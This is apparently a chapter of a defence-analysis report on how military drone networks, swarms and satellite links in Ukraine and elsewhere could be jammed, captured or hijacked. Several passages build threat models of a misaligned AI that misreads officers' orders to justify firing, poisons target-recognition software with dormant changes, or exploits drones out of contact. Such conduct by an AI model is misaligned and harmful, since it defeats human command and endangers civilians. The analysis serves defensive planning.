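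It could also threaten a cut-off without carrying it out. Such threats tend to become less effective, though, because customers look for alternatives. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, acknowledged that the mere possibility of losing Starlink had pushed his country to seek them (DroneXL (2026)). An AI that intended to use this power once, at a decisive moment, would have good reason to run the network flawlessly until then.

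### A second provider and a slow radio

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, thinks Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage, Marine Link reports. He has a point, since Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere, and Ukraine would probably have fought worse without it. But a military can use Starlink without relying on it alone.

Suppose each of two networks is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. An army with one of them loses its link for about 88 hours a year. If the two fail independently, an army with both loses all contact for 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if a shared cause also stops both networks for 0.5 per cent of the time, the army loses all contact for about 45 hours a year.

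Starshield is a poor second network for a Starlink user, because its secure communications rely on the Starlink satellites (Defense News, *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?*, 2026). Amazon's Leo network is a better candidate, and the US Army recently tested it for soldiers in the field (Aviation Week, *U.S. Army Tests Amazon Leo Network Potential For Soldier Connectivity*, 2026). It would give the Pentagon a backup if SpaceX's network failed and more bargaining power in price disputes, such as the one during the Iran war (Jeans, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, 2026). It would help Ukraine less in a dispute with Washington, which could put pressure on both American companies. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes one allied complaint: "We naturally insist that it works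 if we're paying for it." Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract, but that did not prevent the October restriction.

A second link also gives intruders another way in. If a drone obeys orders from either network without checking who signed them, an attacker who captures just one network can retask it. Signed orders remove most of this danger, so an army should require them before it adds the link.

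Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose system collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, called after the July outage for local networks that work without the internet. A backup doesn't have to carry everything, so even a slow radio would be useful. Russia's Gonets satellites, for example, can send only short text messages, which is too little for drone video but enough for an order to turn back.

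## Drone swarms with and without a central controller

Drones that fly close together can pass messages directly to one another, so they may be able to keep coordinating after a satellite link or a headquarters fails. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems that carry out a common mission with limited human control. By that definition, a hundred drones that take off together and follow preloaded routes are a large salvo, but they come much closer to being a swarm if they share information and divide up the remaining targets after some drones are lost.

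Some swarms have no leader. Whether this removes the single point of compromise depends on how the drones divide the work, how they handle false messages, and who supplies their software and goals.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose 100 drones have to search a town. The simplest arrangement is one controller, a program that collects every drone's position and sends each drone its task. The controller needs a working link to all 100 drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes roughly this kind of system. An operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, though it is promoting the technology and offers no comparison with other units.

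In a hierarchy, the 100 drones might form ten groups of ten. One drone in each group leads the other nine, and one of the ten leaders also directs the other leaders. Most drones need to communicate only with their own leader. The swarm also needs a rule for replacing a leader that crashes, and an intruder might use that rule to promote a captured drone.

In an auction, a program announces a task, such as scanning a building. Each drone replies with a bid based on factors such as its distance from the building and its battery level, and the program gives the task to the best bidder. A captured drone can use false bids to win building after building and leave them all unscanned, unless the rules limit each drone to one task at a time. Some auctions have no central auctioneer, and the drones instead pass on the best bid they have received until every drone has the winning bid.

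In a swarm that works by agreement among neighbours, each drone repeatedly compares its heading, or its estimate of a target's position, with those of nearby drones and adjusts its own value towards their average. This needs only short-range radios but takes many rounds of messages. An attacker has no controller to capture, but if one captured drone reports the same false heading in every round and the others keep averaging, they will all gradually turn to that heading.

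| Method | If an intruder captures an ordinary drone | If an intruder captures the most important node | Communication needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 drone lost | All 100 | A link between the controller and every drone |
| Hierarchy | 1 drone lost | 10 for a group leader, 100 for the top leader | Links within each group and between leaders |
| Auction with an auctioneer | 1 drone lost, plus any tasks it wins falsely | All 100 | An announcement, up to 100 bids and an award for each task |
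| Agreement among neighbours | Possibly all 100, if the drones take plain averages | No such node | Short-range links and many rounds |

### The OFFSET trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme to let one person direct 250 cheap drones and ground robots in a city. The last trial took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town about 300 metres across.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the system that a Northrop Grumman team brought to the trial. A single operator ran 174 of the team's 274 vehicles at once. That operator worked with a commander, an engineer, a field officer and eight or nine support staff, so the ratio was about 14 vehicles per person when everyone is counted.

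The paper uses a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can manage. If a robot can work unattended for time *NT* and takes time *IT* to instruct, the limit is (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*. With 55 seconds of unattended work and 5 seconds of instruction, the limit is 12, the top of the eight-to-twelve range that earlier research found. At 5 seconds each, one round of orders to 174 vehicles would take more than 14 minutes.

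The team's operator therefore gave orders to groups of vehicles. In one mission, the operator deployed every available vehicle with nine commands and 14 shapes sketched on a map. An intruder at the operator's laptop could have deployed them with just as few inputs.

The software turned each command into tasks and auctioned them through one central program. The team preferred this to a distributed auction because it gave the operator clearer control and reduced radio traffic. Traffic was a serious problem because the standard messaging software had failed with more than a few tens of vehicles on the network.

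That network was a mesh, in which vehicles relay one another's messages, and the paper says the mesh eliminated single points of failure. But the orders it carried came from one auction program, which the paper calls "fracture critical" because nobody could command the swarm if the program failed or lost contact. The team planned to run the program on the vehicles. This would help if the original crashed, but it could make the swarm easier to capture if every copy had the authority to assign tasks to other vehicles.

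The operator also had a separate emergency channel that could make all the aircraft land and switch off their motors. Any trial over people needs a similar safeguard, but whoever controls the channel can ground every aircraft.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a fleet of 183 vehicles, none costing more than about $3,900. A central program called the dispatcher sent tasks to the nearest suitable vehicles, but each vehicle planned its own route. An intruder who captured the dispatcher could have chosen the vehicles' destinations but not their exact paths. All messages went through a cellular base station, and vehicles could lose contact when a building or tree blocked the signal.

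According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the commander's estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, though the missions still succeeded. An overloaded commander would probably not notice that one vehicle had a strange task.

### Swarms in Ukraine and China

Militaries have publicized drone swarms for at least a decade. In 2016 the United States released more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets and said they had shown "collective decision-making", according to To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. The Israeli military told local media in 2021 that it had used a swarm in Gaza, but appears not to have discussed swarms since.

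In June 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. The size of the swarm is little indication of how it would cope with an enemy or how much of the coordination happened on board. A smaller Chinese test is more informative. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest with no central controller. Each drone planned its own path and broadcast it to the others so they could avoid a collision. The method relies on these broadcasts being accurate, so a captured drone could make its neighbours swerve by broadcasting a false path.

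Combat swarms are still small. As of August 2026, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used true swarms at scale, according to Militarnyi. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed drones at once, but there is no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves in flight. Ukraine's drones coordinate better, but in much smaller groups.

The company Swarmer makes the best-known Ukrainian swarm software. An operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones divide the scouting and striking among themselves and adjust when one is lost. According to Wall Street Journal figures from September 2025, cited by the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, units typically flew three drones together and sometimes eight, the company had tested groups of 25, and a mission took three people instead of nine.

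Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report that Swarmer's software has "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help develop the software, and their figure doesn't show how many of those missions involved several drones. The figure does suggest that many Ukrainian drones now depend on one supplier. Renaissance Capital (2026) describes Swarmer's main product as a software layer built into drones, and reports that the company raised $15 million when it sold shares to the public in March. An army that relies on a company of this size should probably help pay for the company's security.

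### One false heading among seven

Engineers can make agreement among neighbouring drones much harder to disrupt. Suppose seven drones are choosing a common heading and report 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 90 degrees, and the last drone is faulty or captured. The mean of all seven headings is 23.1 degrees, while the mean of the other six is 12. Over 10 kilometres, that error of 11.1 degrees would take the swarm about 2 kilometres off course.

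If the drones discard the highest and lowest reports, the mean of the other five is 62/5, or 12.4 degrees, and the swarm ends up only about 70 metres off course. A less extreme false report from the captured drone wouldn't increase the error. Any report above 14 gives the same 12.4, and any report below 10 gives 11.6, so the captured drone can shift the mean only within a range of 0.8 degrees.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc et al., 2013) studies a slightly different rule. Each drone assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are faulty. It discards up to *F* reports higher than its own value and up to *F* lower ones, then averages the rest with its own. With *F* = 1, the drone heading 10 degrees has no lower report to discard, so it drops only the 90 and gets 12.0. The other honest drones drop both the 90 and the 10 and get 12.4. After one round the honest headings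 span 0.4 degrees, down from 4, and further rounds bring them closer.

The result depends on *F*, the number of values dropped from each end. If the drone that reported 14 is also captured and reports 90, the mean is 27.6 degrees when *F* is 1. Raising *F* to 2 brings it back to 12.3 degrees.

The rule also needs a well-connected network. If a single radio link joins two squads, one heading 10 degrees and the other 50, the drone at each end of the link will discard the other squad's report as extreme, and the squads will separate even though every drone reports its heading correctly. LeBlanc and colleagues worked out how many links between groups are enough to prevent this. Jamming that removes links can therefore weaken the protection against false messages.

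### Agreeing on an order when some members lie

Drones in a swarm can average their headings, but they have to agree on a choice such as whether to attack or retreat. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, might be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's. The paper proves that, if messages are unsigned, *n* participants can guarantee this against *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

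A commander and two lieutenants can't reliably agree on an order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives an order to attack, but lieutenant B reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or B is lying, and A can't tell which. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each loyal lieutenant can then compare three reports and follow the majority.

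Seven drones can therefore withstand two traitors, and the 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell could in theory have withstood 57. With the original method, seven drones must exchange 156 messages (6 + 30 + 120) to agree on one order when two may be traitors. Later methods need fewer, but a swarm whose radios are already overloaded would probably use such checks only for its most important decisions, such as whether to open fire.

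If every order carries a signature that can't be forged, a captured drone can't invent an order from the commander. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) shows that the uncaptured drones can then agree on an order, however many others have been captured. But a captured drone can still sign a false report from its own sensors, so a swarm that signs its messages should also discard extreme readings.

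Byzantine agreement ensures that the loyal drones all respond to an order in the same way, but not that the order is a good one. If an intruder has captured the headquarters that issues the order, a well-protected swarm might carry out a malicious attack more reliably than a badly protected one.

### One update for all seven

These guarantees also assume that only a few members are faulty, and one bad update installed on all seven drones breaks that assumption. Suppose the drones' true headings are between 10 and 14 degrees and the update adds 40 degrees to each reported heading. The drones will report between 50 and 54 degrees, drop the highest and lowest values, and settle on about 52. Their reports agree as closely as before, so none stands out as faulty.

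Such an update can spread quickly. The Northrop Grumman team could load new software onto 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, updating all 174 would take less than an hour. A swarm of seven drones can tolerate at most two traitors, so no more than two drones could run the same code if the swarm is to withstand a bad release. It would need at least four independent versions, which is more than most buyers would pay for.

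A swarm without a central controller can still get its goals from a single source. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET project that connected a decentralised search method to a mission-planning program. With this kind of method, the vehicles spread out on their own but spend more time in the areas that a shared map marks as important, so whoever draws the map decides where the swarm concentrates.

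The membership list is another weak point. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, seven honest drones can outvote three invented ones, because 10 participants can withstand three traitors. A fourth invented member would break the guarantee, because withstanding four traitors takes 13 participants and the swarm would have only 11. The office that issues the keys proving membership therefore needs as much protection as a controller would.

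A swarm can fly without a central controller and still depend on a central source for its software, goals and membership. A misaligned AI that controlled one drone would have little influence over a swarm that discards extreme reports. But if it prepared the software release or drew the map, it could steer the whole swarm, and the drones' checks on one another would not expose it.

### Spoken orders

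The Pentagon is looking for software that would give swarms a new central source of orders. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, and two partners launched a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in prizes. DIU (2026) describes the orchestrator as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution".

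Commanders need drone swarms because they can't spare enough troops to fly drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do (Defense One, 2026). Industry interest is also strong. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes a separate Pentagon swarm event with 25 companies. But the contest's results won't be published until it ends, according to Newsroom America, so there are no public figures on how often the software misunderstands an order.

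An officer might say, "Watch the bridge and stay south of the river." Software then has to turn this into tasks for perhaps 100 drones, choosing each one's position, altitude and response to anyone who approaches. If the drones check that the tasks came from the officer's account, the check will pass, even though the software rather than the officer wrote them.

A misaligned AI that translates an officer's orders into drone commands would already have access to and authority over every drone the officer commands, so it would not need to steal an account or forge a signature. It could also stay close to the officer's words, for example by treating "secure the bridge" as permission to fire on a boat. The officer might blame a misunderstanding, and sometimes that would be the right explanation.

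Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the contest's sponsors at its launch, wanted the human to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A summary from the same AI would be poor evidence of what the system is doing. It would be better to have a separate, simpler program draw the actual tasks on a map before the drones accept them. Checking 100 tasks at five seconds each would take more than eight minutes, so officers would probably look closely only at those that involve weapons.

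The drones could also enforce fixed limits, such as never firing outside a marked area. A different officer would have to set those limits through a separate program. Otherwise, a compromised translator could widen the area before sending the attack order.

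## Jamming in Ukraine and the move to onboard autonomy

A drone can check who signed an order only if it receives the order. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that many orders never arrive, so both have begun to field drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. This onboard autonomy makes a drone much harder to hijack in flight, but it also keeps the owner from calling it back.

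### How jamming breaks three links

A small attack drone may depend on three radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, another carries video back, and a third carries satellite navigation signals, such as GPS, that the drone uses to calculate its position.

A jammer drowns out a drone's control signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise at the drone is (10,000/200)², or 2,500, times stronger than the commands. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and larger ones that cover far more ground.

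The video receiver is beside the pilot, so a jammer near the target has less effect on it, but a hill or building can block the video signal. Satellite signals are easy to jam because they are very faint when they reach the ground. An enemy can also spoof them by sending false signals that make the drone miscalculate its position. Spoofing can push a drone off course but can't give it a new target.

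Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the team's sorties, and that Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning did so in about 3 per cent more.

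### New frequencies and long cables

The simplest response to jamming is to change frequency, but this doesn't work for long. An officer in Ukraine's Azov Corps says in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that Russian forces can jam a whole new set of frequencies within a month.

Frequency hopping works better. The drone and ground station keep switching channels in an order that only they know, so the jammer has to spread its power. If it covers 100 channels, each gets 1 per cent of that power. In the example above, the noise would then be as strong as the commands when the drone was 1 kilometre from the jammer, and 25 times stronger than them at 200 metres. Hopping therefore lets the drone get closer, but the link may fail in the final approach.

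Satellite navigation can improve too. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit the bombs' greater accuracy to modernised satellite navigation.

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light, so it doesn't need radio. Jajcay, who had not flown one, says the cable can snag, the drone can't safely circle a target, and a model with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone. But because no radio transmitter drains its battery, the drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

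According to the Atlantic Council, Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Kursk unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine then bought them in large numbers. Its defence ministry counted 374,000 delivered under state contracts in 2025, and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026 (*Defense Ministry updates fiber-optic drone procurement*, 2026). Fibre-optic models rose from about a fifth of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70 per cent in September (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*).

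The cable also makes both armies dependent on China. The Kyiv Independent reports that they import most of it from there, often from the same suppliers, and that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to $2,500. China could therefore ground many of these drones by stopping exports, though only after stocks ran out.

### Navigation by camera and guidance in the last 500 metres

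Other drones replace the links with software. In visual navigation, an onboard computer compares the camera's view of roads and rivers with stored satellite images. Ukraine's defence ministry says these images are kept in the drone's own memory (quoted in Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*).

CSIS describes the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system for terminal guidance, which steers a drone automatically in its final approach. The crew enters a PIN before the flight so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use the targeting function. As the pilot flies towards the target, the screen shows the signal strength. If jamming begins, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. Once the pilot sees a target and locks on, the drone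 steers itself. The pilot can make small corrections only while the link lasts.

The TFL-1, a rival module costing $50 to $100, takes over the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. It takes over just outside the area a portable jammer protects. At 70 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the remaining distance in about 25 seconds.

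### What the hit rates measure

The TFL-1's maker, The Fourth Law, says that it makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds about 10 per cent to the drone's cost (Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*). Other figures vary widely:

| Who measured | How | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | Counted his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025 | 43% | None used |
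| CSIS | Interviewed soldiers and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| A frontline unit, cited by Velhan | Counted its first ten test launches | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| Nemesis brigade, cited by Velhan | A pilot's account of the first 20 combat strikes | Not given | About half |

The CSIS figures may partly repeat an earlier forecast. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters story published by the Christian Science Monitor, cites an official who put ordinary hit rates at 30 to 50 per cent, or 10 per cent for new pilots, and predicted about 80 per cent with AI. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which pilots are used for comparison, since a 75 per cent hit rate is five times that of a pilot who hits 15 per cent of the time but less than twice that of one who hits 40 per cent.

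Twenty strikes are also too few to settle the question. If ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, which includes Jajcay's 43 per cent without guidance. If guidance had saved every sortie that his team lost to enemy jamming, the team's hit rate would have risen to at most 74 per cent. His team mostly attacked targets that another weapon had already hit, which were presumably easier.

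Soldiers disagree about how useful terminal guidance is. A pilot named Mex told Reuters (Pavlov and Hunder, November 2025) that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without it. A pilot in another brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press. In *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a third soldier explains that a gust near the ground can carry a drone off course and that the software can't start a second pass on its own. Terminal guidance probably helps a good deal where jamming is heavy, but measuring the benefit reliably would require the same crews to fly with and without it against similar targets.

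### How many drones use guidance

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Breaking Defense reported that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones.

The deliveries on public record are much smaller. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with Auterion's guidance. With the 33,000 kits Auterion announced in 2025, up to 83,000 drones could depend on one company's software, though crews will have used up many of the earlier ones. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 AI systems in use and sets a goal of equipping every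 frontline drone.

There is no public figure for the share of all missions that use guidance, but a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in three months and that most Hornet strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

Jamming is not the only reason for the change. The Azov officer estimated that it made up only about 10 per cent of the effort against drones, which also included nets, interceptors and men with shotguns. Autonomy also lets one crew launch several drones at once, which an army short of pilots would want even if its radio links were reliable.

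### One sortie, minute by minute

On these longer flights, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the onboard system takes over the search and the final dive, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

Suppose such a drone flies 150 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour and accepts new software only on the ground. Jamming cuts its link after 75 minutes, as it reaches the target area. The table shows who holds each of the four powers. An intruder who has captured that person's account or equipment holds the same power.

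| Time | Give orders | Change the software | Cut off service | Alter what commanders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before: the maker trains and releases the software | Nobody yet | The maker | The maker | Nobody yet |
| Last hour before launch: the crew loads the route, images and target types | Mission planners and the crew | The crew, with the maker's files | The maker, planners or crew | Whoever runs the planning program |
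| 0–75 minutes: the operator flies the drone | The operator | Nobody | The network's owner or an enemy jammer | Whoever runs the ground station or shared display |
| 75–90 minutes: the drone searches, locks on and dives | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever runs the shared display |

In the last 15 minutes, an intruder who has captured headquarters can't retask the drone, and its owner can't stop it, even if a bus pulls up beside the target. During that time, the drone's behaviour depends on the software, images and target types it carried at launch.

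Ukraine's policy is that a human decides whether to strike. The Azov officer said his unit follows it, although the system can find and attack a target without an operator. If jamming cuts the link before the operator has chosen a target, a unit following the policy has to abandon the attack. Heavy jamming therefore gives commanders a constant reason to relax the policy.

Whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone depends partly on the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has and that Russia's V2U comes closest. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select its own target. Both claims can be true, because people still choose which road the Hornet searches and which kinds of vehicle it prioritizes.

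### Control moves to the loading stage

Ukraine's 10,000 Hornets in three months average about 110 a day. An intruder who controlled all their mission planning for one day could misdirect roughly that many. A harmful change to the target-recognition software could affect many more.

Drones that fly without a link may need more software updates on the ground. Russian troops have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse the drones' recognition software, and CSIS notes that makers have to keep retraining it as such tricks appear. Each new version gives an attacker, or an AI that helps prepare the update, another chance to tamper with the software.

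The makers also share training data. The defence ministry lets Ukrainian companies train their software on 5 million labelled battlefield images. Mistakes in this data could cause the same fault in competing products, even if they share no code, so the office that labels the images is a possible single point of compromise.

### Cable, radio or a drone that selects its own target

| | Fibre-optic drone | Jam-resistant radio drone | Drone that selects its own target |
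|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks the link | A snagged or cut cable | A strong or nearby jammer | It needs no link in the final phase |
| Who can redirect it in flight | Its pilot, or an intruder in that ground station | Anyone whose orders it accepts | Nobody, once it is on its own |
| When its owner can recall it | Until impact, if the cable holds | While the radio link holds | Only before the link ends |
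| Crew | One pilot per drone | One pilot, or a program directing many | One crew for several drones |

The fibre-optic drone is the hardest of the three to seize in large numbers. To redirect 5,000 of them at once, an intruder would have to capture 5,000 ground stations or persuade their pilots. Ukraine introduced a single standard for these ground stations in April 2026 to shorten preparation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine overcomes critical obstacle to using fiber-optic drones* (2026). If the stations also came to share software updates, one bad release could reach them all, as the false QBase file might have done. Fibre-optic drones also cannot reach targets 200 kilometres away.

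For longer flights, an army has to weigh the ability to recall drones against the risk of takeover. Suppose it launches 1,000 drones a day and needs to call back ten. A communications link lets it stop those ten attacks, but suppose the link also gives an intruder a 0.1 per cent chance each day of redirecting all 1,000 drones, an average of one a day. On these invented figures, the link prevents ten times as many bad attacks as it causes. But a hijacking of all 1,000 drones might bring down a government, which ten mistaken strikes are unlikely to do.

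A partial solution is to give each drone a radio receiver that accepts only one command, a signed order to abandon the attack. An intruder who stole the signing key could then call off attacks but not redirect them. Jamming would block the order, so the drone should also disarm itself after a fixed time or outside a marked area. Someone other than the mission planner should set both limits.

A misaligned AI that planned missions or trained the recognition software would have access and authority before launch. Once the drones were out of contact, nobody could call them back, which would give the AI time. The AI couldn't correct them in flight either, so it would have to commit to its plan in advance. Crews could still refuse to launch. They can check a route on a map, but they can't tell what a neural network will treat as a target by reading it. Testing it on pictures of their own side's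 trucks wouldn't reveal a dormant change.

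## Attacks on command in Iraq in 1991 and in Chinese doctrine

Instead of jamming the links between drones and their commanders one at a time, an attacker can try to disable the whole force by striking the headquarters, communications and computers it depends on, even if most of its weapons remain intact. The United States tried this against Iraq in 1991, and China has since made it central to its war planning.

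### Warden's five rings

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, argued that planners should treat an enemy as a system and work outwards from its centre. His model divides a state into five rings, and he thought an army in the field had much the same structure. The last column of the table applies the model to a drone force.

| Ring | In a state | In a drone force |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The government and its communications | The commander and the headquarters program |
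| Organic essentials | Energy, food and money | Batteries, ammunition and spare parts |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields and factories | Roads, satellite links and update servers |
| Population | The people | Crews and technicians |
| Fighting forces | The military and police | The drones |

Warden put leadership at the centre of his five rings because only leaders can decide to give in. Attacks on the outer rings pressure leaders or make them physically unable to continue, a condition he called strategic paralysis. Fadok, who compared Warden with the air power theorist John Boyd, describes "parallel, inside-out strikes" on all five. Hitting many targets at about the same time gives the enemy little chance to repair one before losing the next.

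Warden summed up war as physical strength multiplied by morale. By this formula, an enemy whose physical strength has been bombed close to zero will lose even if its morale is excellent. The formula is hard to test because neither quantity has a unit of measurement. Warden thought the attack could be made without bombs, and by 1995 he was listing computer viruses among the possible weapons.

### Forty-three days over Iraq

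Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 10 August, Warden briefed General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander for the region, on a plan for six days of air strikes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strikes were mainly meant to cut Saddam Hussein's control, and Schwarzkopf told Warden's team that the plan was exactly what he wanted.

The campaign that began on 17 January 1991 lasted 43 days and went far beyond Warden's plan. Coalition aircraft carried out more than 42,000 strikes. Nearly 850 of these, about 2 per cent, targeted leadership and communications. The coalition also struck 18 power plants and nine transformer stations, partly to force Iraq's command and air defence systems onto back-up power.

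The attacks on Iraq's command network seemed at first to have worked. On the second day of the ground war, US Marines with an exposed flank waited six hours for an Iraqi counterattack, which turned out to be small and in the wrong place. The Los Angeles Times article *Communications Gone, Iraqis Maneuvered in the Dark* attributed this to the network's destruction.

American analysts who studied the campaign afterwards were more cautious. Just before the ground offensive, US intelligence still counted some 45 leadership and communications targets as working. Saddam was alive, Iraq was still launching missiles, and the links to its army in Kuwait were apparently not completely cut. The strikes had forced officials to move and use back-up communications, and Baghdad probably could not have directed a large, fast-moving battle. But the analysts concluded that the regime was neither paralysed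 nor broken, and they could not say how close it had come to either. Twelve days into the bombing, Iraq had also sent several divisions on a raid into Saudi Arabia, which it could not have done without a working chain of command.

Some links survived partly for political reasons. In February, air force intelligence officers suggested attacking three more bridges in Baghdad to sever communications cables to the Kuwait front. But news coverage of earlier attacks on bridges, and the deaths of civilians in the Al Firdos bunker, had made such targets unacceptable. A misaligned AI attacking the same network through its software might not be restrained by such concerns.

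### What the Iraqis recorded

Woods (2008) examined captured Iraqi records in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*. An Iraqi committee reported soon after the war that the air defences had lost 28 command and control centres. The loss of a switchboard had also cut the regional air defence centres off from their forces. Communications were so poor that the committee had to use the coalition's announcements to estimate how many flights Iraq had faced.

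The committee also claimed that the air defence command centres built to withstand attack had survived undamaged, though Woods notes that coalition analysts concluded the opposite. The committee's admissions of failure are more believable than its claims of success, because Iraqi officers generally needed permission to record negative lessons.

The Iraqis helped weaken their own system by keeping many radars switched off, because coalition missiles could home in on the signals. The threat of attack therefore put radars out of use that the coalition had not hit.

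Dispersal worked better. The committee found that it reduced equipment losses, especially when crews moved aircraft out of their shelters. Missile batteries that moved also survived while the coalition bombed their old positions. But the hidden aircraft contributed little to the fighting, and by an Iraqi count 137 went to Iran, which refused to return them.

After the war, Saddam complained that his officers followed plans word for word and did not counterattack on their own initiative. Woods calls this a well-known weakness of totalitarian armies and doubts that Saddam would have accepted an explanation that blamed his own regime. The six-hour delay is therefore harder to interpret, because officers afraid to act without orders might have been slow even with working telephones. Losing the same links would have done less harm to Van Riper's Red force in the 2002 exercise, because its commanders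 expected to act on broad instructions.

### System destruction warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), studied the 1991 war closely. According to *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND, PLA writers see modern war as a contest between two systems, in which one side can win by disabling the other's system without destroying most of its forces. They also cite the 1999 Kosovo War, which Yugoslavia lost although much of its army survived.

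PLA writers assume that a well-connected force is worth more than the sum of its parts ("1 + 1 > 2") but can be worth less if a part fails ("1 + 1 < 2"). For example, a missile battery that gets its targets from a distant radar may shoot further than one with its own small radar, but if the link fails, only the battery with its own radar can still shoot.

Engstrom finds four kinds of target in the Chinese texts, roughly in order of importance, although PLA writers still debate the details:

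| Target | Aim | Possible example in a drone force |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Isolate parts of the force by hitting data links and key network sites | The satellite link between headquarters and the drones |
| Essential elements | Make functions such as command, reconnaissance or firepower fail or make mistakes | The software that recognises targets |
| Operating structure | Hit the physical nodes of an entire network | Headquarters, ground stations and servers |
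| Tempo | Interrupt the cycle of finding, deciding, attacking and assessing | A drone disabled just before it receives its order |

Disrupting tempo can take much less effort than attacking the operating structure, which may take many accurate strikes over a wide area. If a weapon fails just before its order arrives, the staff have to notice the failure, choose another weapon and start the cycle again.

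These targets include most of the nodes an intruder would need to seize a drone fleet. As with satellite links, though, an intruder would need less access to stop the drones than to retask them.

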